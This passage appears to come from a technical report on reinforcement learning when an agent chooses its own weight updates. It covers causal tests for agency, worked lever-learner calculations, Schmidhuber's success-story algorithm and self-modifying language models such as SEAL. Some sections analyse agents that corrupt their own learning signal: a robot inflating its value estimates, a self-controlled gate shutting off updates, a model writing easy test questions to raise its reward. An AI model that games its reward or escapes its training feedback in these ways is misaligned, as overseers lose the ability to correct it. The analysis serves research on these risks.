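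*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a more demanding test, which counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. In the main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips to the opposite side a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time, and going left 30%. If the cheese were usually on the left, and the mouse had learned this, it would go left. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

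Kenton and colleagues give each variable in a causal model a *mechanism variable*, which sets how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of the mouse's position is the chance of slipping, and the mechanism of its choice is its decision rule. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and sees which others respond. The mouse's choice is a decision because its rule responds to where the cheese tends to be, and would stop responding if the choice no longer affected anything. Getting the cheese is the utility, which is what the agent values for its own sake, because the rule responds to it even when nothing further depends on it.

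An appendix applies this to a learner that pulls levers over two rounds. Its policy in the second round depends on the pull and the payment in the first. Removing the first round from the graph and merging what is left produces a direct link from how the levers pay to how the learner pulls, so the pull is a decision and the payment is its utility. That link runs partly through the weight update, which helps make the pull a decision but is not a decision itself.

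If we froze the weight at 0.25, the learner would keep favouring A whatever rewards the levers gave. Kenton and colleagues regard the process of training by reinforcement as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because a frozen policy no longer adapts. In a case Räz describes, the arrows in the arrow game reverse their meaning after 250 rounds. One version of the learning program drops from over 90% successful blocks to under 10% and then recovers, while a program with the original answers built in drops from a perfect score to zero and stays there.

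To test the update, we have to change what updates do. Suppose someone crosses two wires, so that a higher θ now makes lever B more likely. A fixed rule still adds 0.25 to θ after a good pull of A, which now makes B more likely. The rule does not adapt, so the update is not the learner's action. A learner that names policies for their effects would name "−0.25" instead if it knew about the wires, so its update would count as its action. But the programmer would also have written the fixed rule with the opposite sign if she had known about the wires, so the update counts as an action of the programmer and the rule together. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat is not an agent by itself, but a thermostat together with its design process is.

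The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their examples, a designer's blueprint determines a thermometer, which determines whether the reading is correct. The blueprint is the decision when all three are in the graph, but the thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves the blueprint out. By the same reasoning, a fixed weight update could become a decision if the modeller leaves out the program text that produces it.

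The number of agents in a graph also depends on its level of detail. In their analysis of an actor–critic learner, the critic's prediction is a decision aimed at accuracy, and the actor's choice is a separate decision aimed at a high score from the critic. A coarser graph of the same system contains a single agent. So a prediction inside a learner can be the critic's action without being an action of the whole learner.

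*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues' method finds an agent when the graph includes the mechanism variables but not when it omits them, although the two graphs represent essentially the same causal model. The paper replaces the yes-or-no answer with a continuous measure that needs only an ordinary causal model.

The objection matters particularly for weight updates. Kenton and colleagues keep decision rules among the mechanisms, and they blame some earlier confusion on work that drew a policy as an ordinary variable. The pair-action model draws the choice of a policy as an ordinary variable, so a modeller must decide to treat the update as one before the test can apply to it. The test can also classify only a habit of updating, not the single step from 0 to 0.25, because a mechanism shows up only over many repetitions, after learning has settled.

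An update can also be an output of the policy and still fail the demanding test. Suppose policy "0" names "0.25" after every payment of 1, whatever that name does. The policy selects the update, so this is an update action. But with the wires crossed, the policy would still name "0.25", and every pull of A that paid 1 would make A less likely.

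## What happens to reinforcement when the agent chooses the update

Suppose the lever learner takes two actions in every round. The first is a world action, in which it pulls a lever and receives a payment. A fixed procedure then calculates the prediction error δ. The learner's policy takes δ as input and outputs the second action, a number u that updates the weight from θ to θ + u. Whether the payment reinforces the pull depends on how the policy maps δ to u.

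We can write μ(u|δ) for the probability that the policy chooses the update u after the error δ. On average, the log probability of the lever that the learner just pulled then changes by roughly:

average change in log π(a|s) ≈ Σ μ(u|δ) × [∇ log π(a|s) · u]

The sum runs over all the updates the policy could choose. For a good payment to reinforce the pull, the sum has to be positive, and the good payment has to be what makes it positive. If we lowered only the payment, the sum would have to drop.

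No published source seems to make this whole argument. The cited sources supply individual steps, but the cases, the gate example and the calculations are new to this report.

### Calling a fixed rule an action

The simplest policy always outputs α × δ × ∇ log π(a|s), the update that a fixed outer rule would have made. The sum then has one term, α × δ × ‖∇ log π(a|s)‖², as before. The reward still reinforces the pull, and no experiment on the levers could distinguish this agent from one updated by a fixed outer rule, even if we call the update an action.

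A chosen update is equivalent to a fixed rule only as long as the agent cannot alter the function that turns errors into updates. In a running program, the step size α is a number in memory. If the policy's outputs can change that memory, one update could set α to 0, and the learner would learn nothing from then on, even though the formula would be unchanged. The code that calculates δ could be altered in the same way.

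### A policy that reads the error and decides

Now let the policy respond to the error in any way it likes. The learner starts with θ at 0, pulls A, receives 1 and gets an error of 0.5. What happens to π(A) depends on the update policy:

| What the policy does after the error | π(A) on the next pull |
|---|---|
| Applies the usual update | 0.562 |
| Skips it | 0.500 |
| Reverses it | 0.438 |
| Applies it with probability 0.3 and otherwise skips it | 0.519 on average |

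The error is the same in every row, so a positive error is no longer sufficient for reinforcement.

An error signal doesn't determine an update without a program to act on it. A fixed outer rule supplies that program whatever the agent does. Once the policy selects the update, two agents with the same available actions and rewards can respond differently to the same error, and so can one agent at different times.

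We can also make the opposite mistake and see reinforcement where there is none. A policy might raise θ by 0.25 after every pull of A, whatever A pays. Anyone who saw only the pulls that paid well would report reinforcement, since the learner pulls A more often after each of them. But the learner would also pull A more often after a bad payment. We would find this out only by changing the payment and watching the update.

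A policy can also respond to errors in a way that looks sensible and still ruin the result. Suppose A always pays 1, while B pays 3 one time in five and otherwise nothing, which makes 0.6 on average. A is the better lever. With θ at 0, α at 1 and a prediction of 0.8, the usual updates are:

- A pull of A has an error of 0.2 and raises θ by 0.1.
- A pull of B that pays 3 has an error of 2.2 and lowers θ by 1.1.
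- A pull of B that pays nothing has an error of −0.8 and raises θ by 0.4.

If the learner applies every update, the average change is 0.10 in favour of A. If it skips the update after every negative error, the average change is 0.06 in favour of B, the worse lever. Each update it applies strengthens an action that did better than predicted, but the learner drifts towards B because it ignores the times B did worse than predicted. Williams's theorem about the average update assumes that the learner applies every update.

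Sometimes, though, an agent is right to skip an update. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk on the philosophy of reinforcement learning, de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that biological reward signals are evidence about what he calls basic value, the quantity that a mind tries to estimate and get more of. He compares a reward signal to the retinal signal in depth perception, which updates our representation of distance but is not what that representation is about. On this view, a reward signal that an agent has manufactured for itself is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and an agent that knows where the signal came from can discount it.

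If somebody rigs the lever learner's counter to register a reward of 1 that never arrives, a learner that knows about the rigging should skip the update, whereas a fixed rule would strengthen its tendency to pull the lever. De Font-Reaulx shows that an ordinary temporal-difference rule can learn the right values from noisy signals that are right on average, but not from signals that are systematically wrong, such as one that tracks sugar when what matters is healthy eating. An agent that could choose its updates might correct for that. His talk gives a philosophical account of natural agents without new experiments, so it offers a reason an agent might decline to learn from some errors but doesn't establish that any animal does.

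### Learning without an error

In another of de Font-Reaulx's examples, a person wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less. The person has revised the doughnut's value directly, by inference, without first eating it and getting a disappointing reward.

The lever learner could do the same if it could read and reason. Suppose it finds a note in which the engineer explains that lever A will stop giving rewards tomorrow. With update actions available, it can immediately set θ to −2, which lowers π(A) to 0.119 without any unrewarded pulls. A learner with only a fixed outer rule would first have to pull A and get no reward, probably several times.

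The note does produce a prediction error, because the temporal-difference error includes any change in expected future reward, and the learner's prospects have just got worse. But the error can register this only after the learner has inferred it from the note and lowered its estimate V, so the error is an effect of the inference. The learner's most recent action was also reading the note, so a rule that multiplies the error by the gradient of that action would train the learner to stop reading notes.

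Lowering θ after reading the note is neither reinforcement nor its opposite under the definition used so far, because no result followed a pull. The change still counts as learning, because new information has made the agent's behaviour fit the world better. So an agent that chooses its updates can learn without a reward prediction error.

A program could also get this flexibility without changing its weights. If it planned with a model of its world, or kept the note in its short-term activity, it would still avoid lever A tomorrow. An update action stores the conclusion in the weights, where it remains after the note is gone, which is dangerous if the note was forged. Under standard assumptions, a fixed policy-gradient rule provably moves the weights, on average, in the direction that increases expected reward. An update chosen by reasoning has no such guarantee and is only as good as the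 reasoning. To choose its updates well, the learner needs feedback on which ones were good.

### What one update is worth

The reward that prompted the update can't measure the update's worth, because the learner received that reward before choosing the update. A rule that credited the update with that reward would strengthen whatever the learner did after being rewarded, whether it applied the update or skipped it. Only later errors depend on the choice, so only they can measure its worth, but they are a poor measure even in a very easy problem.

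Suppose lever A always gives a reward of 1 and lever B always gives 0. The weight θ starts at 0, the predicted reward is 0.5 and α is 1. If the learner pulls A, the error is 0.5 and the usual update strengthens A. If it pulls B, the error is −0.5 and the usual update weakens B. Either update raises θ by 0.25. The learner's only update action is a gate that applies or skips this update. The learner then pulls a lever once more and receives a second reward, and θ returns to 0 for the next trial.

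Applying the update raises the expected second payment from 0.500 to 0.562, so "apply" is the better choice by 0.062. But the learner sees only individual payments, each either 1 or 0. The standard deviation of a single payment is about 0.5, eight times the difference the learner must detect, so it will often receive 0 after applying the update or 1 after skipping it.

Suppose a fixed outer rule trains the gate as it would train a lever. The gate has its own weight φ, which starts at 0, so it applies the update half the time. The rule compares the second reward with a prediction of 0.5 and moves φ up or down by 0.25. φ moves in the right direction when the learner applies the update and is rewarded (28.1% of trials) or skips the update and is not rewarded (25%), which is about 53% of trials in total. The rule that trains θ moves it in the right direction every time in this problem.

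We can also ask how many trials a patient statistician would need. If the learner applies the update in n trials and skips it in another n, the standard error of the difference between the average payments is:

√((0.250 + 0.246) / n)

With 128 trials of each kind, the standard error is as big as the difference. The difference reaches two standard errors at about 500 trials of each kind, and a conventional test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting it at about 1,000. But one pull of each lever is enough to show that A is better than B.

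The learner needs fewer trials if the update lasts. Suppose θ stays fixed for m pulls after each gate decision. The difference in total payment is then m times as large, while the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of m, so the number of trials needed is divided by m. With 100 pulls after each gate decision, about ten trials of each kind would be enough. The learner makes fewer gate decisions, but learning takes about as long because the total number of pulls hardly changes.

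Discounting later rewards limits how far the number of trials can fall. With a discount rate γ and an update that lasts indefinitely, the number falls by a factor of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 the factor is 19, which reduces 1,000 trials of each kind to about 53. For γ = 0.99 the factor is 199, which reduces them to about five.

This assumes that the learner makes no other updates while it waits. A learner that updates after every pull will have made a hundred updates after a hundred pulls. It again faces a credit assignment problem, now over updates instead of actions, because any of the hundred might be responsible for a good run.

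A learner can avoid some of this problem by judging a habit of updating instead of a single update. If the prediction is held at 0.5, a learner that always applies the usual update raises π(A) to about 0.87 after ten updates, while one that never applies it stays at 0.5. Over pulls 2 to 11, the first learner collects about 7.5 on average and the second about 5.0. The standard deviation of each total is about 1.5, so half a dozen runs of each learner should usually be enough to show which habit is better. A habit is much easier to evaluate than a single update because small improvements build on each other.

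### Where the regress stops

So far, a fixed outer rule has updated the gate's weight φ. But the learner could also choose the updates to φ, perhaps through a second gate with its own weight. Something would then have to train that gate. A finite machine can't contain an endless stack of gates, so what happens to reinforcement depends on how the stack ends.

The chain of choices about updates may end in a fixed learning rule, as in the gate example. Reinforcement then returns one level up, where it acts on the gate's choices. If a positive error follows the choice to "apply", the rule makes "apply" more likely, using the same formula as for the levers, and the learner can't prevent this.

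In the gate example, the payments eventually reinforce the *pulls* as well, because applying the update raises the next expected payment and so the outer rule trains the gate to open. But suppose the effect of θ is reversed, so that a higher θ makes B more likely. Applying the usual update now lowers the next expected payment from 0.500 to 0.438, and the same outer rule trains the gate to skip the update. From then on, a good payment for A has no effect on how often the learner pulls A. A fixed rule at the top therefore guarantees that better-than-predicted results strengthen the choice of updates. It supports reinforcing ordinary actions only where that leads to more reward, as far ahead as the rule counts reward.

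The stack may also end in something fixed that isn't a learning rule, such as a last gate built to apply its update with probability 0.3 forever, the way the processor executes instructions, or the laws of physics. None of these multiplies an error by a gradient. So the fact that something must be fixed doesn't imply that a fixed *reinforcement* rule is at the top. If an agent's policy chooses every update and the hardware only carries out its choices, the agent learns whatever its starting policy leads it to learn, and that policy might ignore rewards altogether.

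If one policy chooses the updates to all the weights, including the weights that choose the updates, there may be no top level. In a simple version, the gate controls changes to its own weight φ. With the gate open half the time, the average change in φ under a fixed outer rule is 0.016 per trial in favour of opening it further. If that change must pass through the gate, the average halves to 0.008. If a run of bad luck then leaves the gate open only 5% of the time, the average change drops to 0.003 under the fixed rule, about a fifth of its earlier value, and to 0.00015 under the gate's own control, about a fiftieth.

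A nearly shut gate that controls its own updates will stay nearly shut for a very long time, even though opening it would increase reward. Chance makes this worse, because the updates to φ are mostly noise and a random walk spends the most time where it moves least. If the gate ever shuts completely, no later error can open it, however large. The agent still computes prediction errors, which still measure how its results differ from its predictions, but they no longer affect what it does.

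Designers can avoid the trap by keeping a small part of the learning system outside the agent's control. In one of Jürgen Schmidhuber's designs, the policy controls parts of its own learning procedure, but a fixed check compares the policy's recent average reward with its lifetime average and undoes the changes if the recent average is lower.

### Feedback for predictions and feedback for actions

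The gate took about 2,000 trials to evaluate, half of each kind, because the learner never finds out what the next payment would have been if it had chosen differently. Abram Demski, who created Emmy and Alexei with Garrabrant, generalizes this problem in *The Credit Assignment Problem*. He claims that a system needs an update that is more likely than not to be an improvement in order to learn. A system learning to predict gets such updates automatically, because it sees what happened and can move its prediction towards it. A system learning to act doesn't, because it can't tell from a reward which of its earlier actions earned it or what the other actions would have earned. Even if it could match every reward to the right action, it wouldn't know whether that action was good.

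Suppose we move the gate from the policy to a separate prediction that the learner keeps for lever A. The prediction starts at 0.5, and the gate controls whether it rises to 0.75 after a payment of 1. At the next pull, A pays 1 again, so the new prediction is off by 0.25 and the old one would have been off by 0.5. The learner can calculate both errors from the same payment because the payment didn't depend on the prediction. So one more pull of A shows that the update improved the prediction, while the update to the policy took about 2,000 trials to test.

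Predictions also tend to come with richer feedback than rewards. *Is RL involved in sensory processing?*, an essay about the brain, compares a reward to telling a student that their essay was bad, and a prediction error in many dimensions to adding that the paragraphs should be shorter. It also notes that predictive learning avoids the problem of "wishful thinking". A creature whose vision was trained by reward might learn to see whatever was pleasant.

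Demski calls the missing feedback for actions the "gradient gap". The usual way to close it, as in actor–critic methods, is to learn both a prediction of future reward, which has its own feedback, and a policy, which improves by following the predictions. Demski concludes that learning to act seems to need two layers, with an "incorruptible" predictor underneath that the agent's goals must not influence.

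Demski's fear of corruption comes partly from the history of the field. In the 1970s John Holland began work on classifier systems, which were made up of many small rules. A rule that produced a good output received money and passed some back to the rules that had activated it. Parasitic rules undermined this scheme, because a rule could accumulate money by activating useful rules without contributing anything itself. Demski thinks that when the parts of a system can influence which of them get credit, they may end up competing for credit rather than for results.

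Demski calls the post "slightly crazy" and the part about where updates come from "intuitive/conjectural", and he discusses two exceptions. The first is evolution, which improves designs without predicting anything, because each organism's reproductive success is already the feedback it needs. But a single animal can't use that feedback to learn during its life, since evolution works through deaths. The second is policy-gradient methods, which credit all the actions that came before a reward and let the mistakes cancel out. Demski suspects that these methods rely on the assumption that the agent keeps returning to the same situations, though he is unsure which assumptions are essential.

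This suspicion needs a small correction, because Williams's theorem describes the average update at the current weights and holds even if the agent never sees the situation again. Repetition is needed only to cancel the noise. For ordinary actions, it is often reasonable to count on repetition, since the levers are still there after each pull. Update actions are harder to repeat, because each update the learner applies changes its weights, so a slightly different learner makes the next choice. The gate example avoided this problem by resetting θ to 0 after every trial, which a programmer can do but the learner in the example could not.

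So the gradient gap is wider for updates than for ordinary actions, and a learner that chooses updates needs a good predictor even more. But update actions may also change the predictor. When the can-collecting robot valued a high battery at 5 and a low one at 3, finding two cans and draining the battery gave an error of −0.3. Suppose the robot can edit its estimates, and sets the value of a low battery to 10. The same outcome now gives an error of 2 + 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 6. Although a fixed rule for the policy is still sound, it will strengthen the search that drained the battery, because the error no longer measures whether things went better than the robot had reason to expect.

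If a separate fixed rule trains the estimates, the mistake doesn't last. While its battery stays low, the robot fails to collect the rewards that an estimate of 10 implies, so the rule lowers the estimate. This protects the predictor because the robot can't switch the rule off. Hibbard's self-modifying agent has this protection by definition, since it can't choose its predictions. If the robot can skip updates to its estimates as well, it can keep the estimate of 10.

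In the lever problem, the prediction is only a baseline, so a false one changes the noise in the updates but not their average. The robot's false estimates do more harm because they take the place of rewards that haven't arrived yet. If the estimate for one state is too high, the actions that lead there look better than they are.

No shield of this kind is complete, because even if the robot can't edit its estimates, it still chooses where to go, and therefore which estimates get tested. If it never lets its battery run low, it never corrects its wrong estimate for a low battery.

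The shield also has drawbacks. *The Credit Assignment Problem* objects that it keeps practical concerns out of prediction, where they belong to some extent, because an agent with limited computing power should concentrate on predicting the things that matter to it. De Font-Reaulx's doughnut example raises a related problem, because there inference improves the value estimate, which a strict shield would prevent.

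One compromise is to let the agent choose updates to its predictor but judge those updates only by later accuracy, which the lever A example suggests is easy to do. One part of the agent would then choose updates for accuracy, while another would choose actions for reward. Demski finds this unsatisfying because it looks like two agents sharing a body, and the one that acts would have an interest in breaking free of the one that predicts. If it succeeded, it would lose the feedback that taught it to act.

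### Whether an embedded agent can follow a gradient

In an online discussion about learning and the brain, one participant made the stronger claim that a learner that is part of the world can't be modelled as taking a gradient at all. When engineers train a network to predict text, they calculate how its error would have changed if its weights had been slightly different. But a creature that has just moved a piece of fruit towards its mouth has only its past and present observations, and it may have no idea whether a slightly different movement would have brought more reward. The participant suggested that brains solve this problem by learning a model of reward and then training another part of the brain to do whatever the model scores highly, an arrangement close to Demski's two layers.

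Another participant replied that embeddedness has little to do with the problem, and that seems right. Even a learner outside its environment lacks information about the actions it didn't take. Alexei plays his video game from outside it, but he doesn't know what would have happened if he had jumped a moment later, unless he can reload the game. REINFORCE doesn't need this information, because it uses only the reward received and the gradient of the log probability the learner assigned to the action it took.

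The reply also pointed to a formal theory in which agents are fully part of the world and still have counterfactuals, or answers about what would have happened otherwise. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel describe agents whose hypotheses cover physical states and computations together. An operation called the bridge transform determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe is running. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later account of the theory, such an agent doesn't regard itself as inherently special. The theory is a good answer to the claim that an embedded agent can't have counterfactuals in principle, but it doesn't show that a learning system could calculate them quickly enough to train on.

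Embeddedness does cause a different problem. Demski and Garrabrant point out that Emmy takes only one action, so it isn't clear what it means for her to choose a better action than the others. The same problem applies to her choice of update.

A more practical difficulty is that the gradient of log π(a|s) depends on the learner's own policy. In an ordinary program, a fixed outer rule reads the policy's probabilities directly from memory. An embedded agent that computes its own updates may have to rely on a model of itself, and that model may be wrong.

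For instance, let A pay 1 and B pay 0.8, with a prediction of 0.5. The learner pulls each lever half the time but estimates that it pulls A 90% of the time. It therefore computes a gradient of 0.1 instead of 0.5 when it pulls A, which raises θ by only 0.05, and a gradient of −0.9 instead of −0.5 when it pulls B, which lowers θ by 0.27. On average the weight moves by 0.11 towards B, the worse lever, where the correct updates would have moved it by 0.05 towards A. The rewards and prediction errors were accurate, and each update strengthened the lever just pulled, as it should after a positive error. The updates were the wrong size because the learner's estimate of how likely it was to pull each lever was wrong.

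## Learners whose weight updates are selected by reward

A learner can change its weights, wait, and undo the change if rewards get worse, which requires neither a gradient nor a model of itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber built a method on this idea in the 1990s, and researchers have since found other ways to apply reward to the updates themselves. Each of these systems still has a part that the learner can't change.

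### Undoing changes that don't pay

*Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 2011) summarises a method for an agent whose policy can carry out any computation, including one that alters the policy, so every new weight value comes from an update action. A fixed bookkeeping procedure, the success-story algorithm, checks the agent's changes and can undo them, but it does not introduce new ones.

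When the agent is about to change itself, the procedure saves a checkpoint. This holds the time, the total reward so far and the old values of whatever the agent changes. The checkpoints form a stack, with the newest on top. Let v₁, v₂, …, vₖ be the times of the checkpoints still on the stack, t the present time and R(t) the total reward up to t. At each evaluation, the surviving changes must satisfy:

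R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(v₁))/(t − v₁) < … < (R(t) − R(vₖ))/(t − vₖ)

Each fraction is the average reward per step since some moment. The first covers the agent's whole life, and the others start from successively later checkpoints, so the inequality requires reward to have come in faster since each change than since the one before it. If the inequality fails, the procedure restores the values saved at the newest checkpoint, removes that checkpoint and tests again.

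In this trace with invented numbers, the agent makes changes 1 to 4 at steps 100, 200, 300 and 400:

| Step | Total reward | Rate since start | Since change 1 | Since change 2 | Since change 3 | Since change 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 0.200 | 0.300 | – | – | – | Keep 1 |
| 300 | 55 | 0.183 | 0.225 | 0.150 | – | – | Undo 2, keep 1 |
| 400 | 90 | 0.225 | 0.267 | – | 0.350 | – | Keep 1 and 3 |
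| 600 | 95 | 0.158 | 0.170 | – | 0.133 | 0.025 | Undo 4 and 3, keep 1 |

The total at step 100 was 10. Change 3 passes at step 400 and fails at step 600, although the 200 low-reward steps all came after change 4. Change 3 may have been good, but the procedure uses only totals and can't separate its effect from change 4's. Demski, in *The Credit Assignment Problem*, compares such an agent to a person who responds to a rough period by forgetting everything since some point before it began.

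When the agent in this system pulls a lever and gets an unusually good payment, it becomes no more likely to pull that lever again unless its policy responds by changing itself. The reward rate after that change then determines whether the change stays. An early change can affect how the agent makes later ones, so the reward rate since the early change also reflects the later changes it led to. The method therefore handles learning to learn without a separate level for it.

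The agent also controls when evaluations happen. As in the gate example, a few payments are weak evidence about a small update, so an agent that evaluates itself after ten pulls will keep and discard changes largely by luck. Schmidhuber argues that the agent learns to put off evaluation until its reward statistics are reliable. According to Demski, this requires only that the environment reward good policies reliably enough for them to survive by setting a long enough evaluation period. The same situations don't have to keep recurring.

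The inequality describes only the past, however, and a change that has increased reward so far may stop doing so. Schmidhuber's *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (1994), the report that introduced the method, opens with the argument that, in general, nothing can be learned. For almost all relations between bit strings, having some of the pairs doesn't help to compute the rest. Any method that learns from experience therefore relies on the world being more regular than that.

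### When rewards fall whatever the agent does

Demski's counterexample takes any environment and subtracts the time t from the reward at step t. The best action at each step doesn't change, but rewards now fall steadily, and Schmidhuber's agent can't learn at all.

Suppose a learner's reward before the subtraction averages 0.5 per step until its first change at step 100, then stays at the maximum of 1 per step. By step 200, the subtraction has lowered its reward by an average of 150.5 per step since the change and 100.5 per step over its whole life. Its reward rate is therefore −149.5 since the change and −99.75 overall. Because the rate since the change is lower than the overall rate, the procedure undoes a perfect change.

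If rewards fall by 1 per step, a first change that adds d to each reward passes the test at step t only if d > t/2. Waiting for better statistics raises this threshold, because t grows. A slower decline only delays the problem. If rewards fall by 0.001 per step, the condition becomes d > 0.0005t, and a change that adds 0.5 to each reward fails from step 1,000 onwards. When rewards rise, the test can accept harmful changes. If they rise by 0.001 per step, a first change that subtracts 0.5 from each reward passes at any evaluation after step 1,000.

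A prediction error handles a declining reward better because it compares the reward with a prediction instead of with past rewards. A policy-gradient learner subtracts the same baseline for both levers, so including the decline in that baseline cancels it exactly and leaves the updates unchanged. To do this, the learner must predict the decline, which requires a predictor that can represent time. Demski notes that AIXI could predict it without trouble.

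### Networks that output their own weight changes

The success-story algorithm doesn't specify how an agent generates its changes. One way is to use a *self-referential* network, which controls its own weights as well as its activity.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so a network that changes its own weights doesn't have enough outputs to give each weight its own. It has to use each output in many weight changes. *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) does this with an outer product, which multiplies every number in one list by every number in another. For example, the lists (1, −0.5) and (0.2, 0.4) give the four changes 0.2, 0.4, −0.1 and −0.2. Two lists of 1,000 numbers give a million changes, one for each weight in the layer.

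In their network, a weight matrix W turns each input into an output y, such as a choice of action, and three more items: a key k, a query q and a set of learning rates β. The network then applies W to the key, which gives v̄, and to the query, which gives v. The update is:

new W = W + σ(β) (ψ(v) − ψ(v̄)) ⊗ ψ(k)

Here ⊗ is the outer product, σ maps the learning rates to between 0 and 1, and ψ maps the other numbers to between −1 and 1. The update moves the matrix's response to the key towards its response to the query. Because the same matrix produces the key, the query and the learning rates, each update also changes how the network makes the next one.

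The network itself produces both terms in the difference ψ(v) − ψ(v̄), and no reward appears in the formula, although the difference looks like a prediction error with v as the correct answer. A random network of this kind changes itself all the time, and most of its changes are useless.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber use reward to select among self-modified versions of a network, with a procedure they call fitness monotonic execution. It keeps a collection of versions and repeatedly picks one to run, favouring those with a higher average reward. The chosen version interacts with the environment for a set number of steps, modifying itself along the way, and the modified version is added to the collection. Versions that earn more reward therefore get more running time and more chances to change themselves. Unlike the success-story algorithm, which follows a single history of modifications and undoes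 changes that turn out to be mistakes, this procedure can explore many histories at once.

Their first test was a two-lever problem in which one lever gave a reward of 1 and the other 0. Starting from random weights, the system took about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection to find a version that always chose the rewarded lever. This was no faster than hill climbing, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps the best result. On Cartpole, where the task is to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, the system improved faster than hill climbing with tuned noise and reached a policy that balanced the pole for about 100 steps. Kirsch and Schmidhuber conclude that selection had favoured good ways of self-modifying as well as good policies. The evidence for this is suggestive, since it comes from five random seeds and one small task.

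They also tried a version of the lever problem in which the good and bad levers swapped at random intervals. The network learned to switch levers after a swap, but only when it received its reward as an input. The fixed procedure used reward to decide which versions of the network ran more often, and the surviving versions also changed themselves in response to it. The changes of lever come from a way of updating that selection produced, like the gate that learned to open, although they look like ordinary reinforcement.

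Self-modification doesn't extend what a network can compute. Kirsch and Schmidhuber note that a large enough network with fixed weights and a memory could store a self-referential network's weights in that memory and imitate it exactly. (In the lever example, the policy on histories imitated the changing weight in the same way.) They argue that self-reference matters when no outside algorithm sets the weights, because a weight that the network couldn't change would then never get a sensible value. They leave open whether their selection procedure is itself a minimal outside optimiser. The procedure never calculates how a weight should change, but it favours changes that lead to reward, and the network can't alter it.

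### Language models that write their own training data

Kirsch and Schmidhuber described their own experiments as minimalistic. Later researchers applied reward to the updates of language models, but they usually kept a standard training algorithm and let the model influence what went into it. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write the text that a fixed procedure then trained it on. They call the system SEAL and the text a *self-edit*, which can also contain training settings such as the learning rate.

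In their main experiment, the model learns facts from a passage in four steps:

1. The model reads the passage and writes a list of its implications.
2. A standard fine-tuning procedure trains the model on the passage and the list, which changes its weights from θ to θ′.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without access to it. Its accuracy is the reward.
4. An outer procedure returns to θ and changes it so that the model becomes more likely to write self-edits like those that earned a high reward.

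The inner update, from θ to θ′, depends on errors in predicting text and doesn't use reward. In the last step, reward reinforces the *writing* of a self-edit, under a rule the model can't alter. The updates the model causes during training are only trials, since the outer procedure discards θ′ once it has the reward.

Zweiger and colleagues found two common reinforcement-learning methods unstable here and chose a simpler one. For each of 50 passages, the model wrote five self-edits. The researchers tested each one three times, kept the best and fine-tuned the model to write it. This amounts to a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for the chosen self-edit and 0 for the rest. The method doesn't predict reward, but choosing the best of five partly serves as a baseline, because a self-edit is rewarded only if it does better than the other four.

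The arrangement also makes a single update much easier to judge than it was for the gate learner, because SEAL tries five updates from identical weights and tests each one immediately. This takes a lot of computation. Each trial requires 30 to 45 seconds of fine-tuning and testing, and a training round of 750 trials takes about six hours on two high-end processors. The method also relies on an experimenter who can restore the old weights, and an agent acting in the world may not have one.

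After two rounds, Zweiger and colleagues evaluated the system on 200 new passages with 974 questions. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model. In one test, it learned each passage separately, and in the other it learned all 200 together. The table gives the percentage of questions it answered correctly:

| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
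| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own implications, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Rewarding the self-edits added 7.3 points when the model learned passages separately and 2.8 when it learned them together. The 0.7-point lead over GPT-4.1, a much larger model, amounts to only about seven questions, so it is weak evidence of an advantage. Some of the improvement may have come from more detailed self-edits, since asking the model for longer lists also helped, though reinforcement learning added a similar amount on top of that.

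In another experiment, a smaller model chose how to train itself on grid puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, given a few solved examples of each. It selected ways of generating extra examples, such as rotating the grids, and set the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. After reinforcement learning on 11 puzzles, it wrote five self-edits for each of eight new ones, and 29 of the 40 (72.5%) led to a correct answer. Before reinforcement learning, 20% of its self-edits did, and without any weight update the model solved none of the puzzles. A configuration designed by people solved all eight, but Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that a good configuration could solve.

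The updates worked less well in sequence. When the model received a stream of passages and kept its new weights after each one, its accuracy on earlier passages declined gradually but didn't collapse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It is unsurprising here because the reward covered only the passage the model had just learned, so a self-edit that damaged older knowledge could receive as much reward as one that didn't. Zweiger and colleagues suggest including a penalty for forgetting in the reward.

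"Self-Adapting Language Models" suggests that the model could write its own test questions, because SEAL currently needs a set of questions for every passage. This would remove a bottleneck but give the model influence over its reward as well as its updates. If the model wrote easy questions, nearly every self-edit would score well.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) builds on SEAL and defines a self-edit more broadly, as an executable procedure by which a system intends to modify itself so that it later does better at a task. A self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that gathers new data or rewrites the software around the model. But both SEAL and the 2026 paper restrict self-edits to training data and settings, which a fixed operator converts into weight changes.

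Under Kenton and colleagues' test, a self-edit counts as the model's own update action while reinforcement learning is running, but not after it has finished. Suppose someone altered the fine-tuning procedure so that training on a statement made the model less likely to recall it. A model still in reinforcement learning would learn to write different self-edits, but a finished model would keep writing the old ones. Zweiger and colleagues also describe a possible version in which a teacher model writes the self-edits and a separate student model receives them. The edits would then be ordinary world actions by the teacher, even though the fine-tuning would be the same.

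### An update rule found by search

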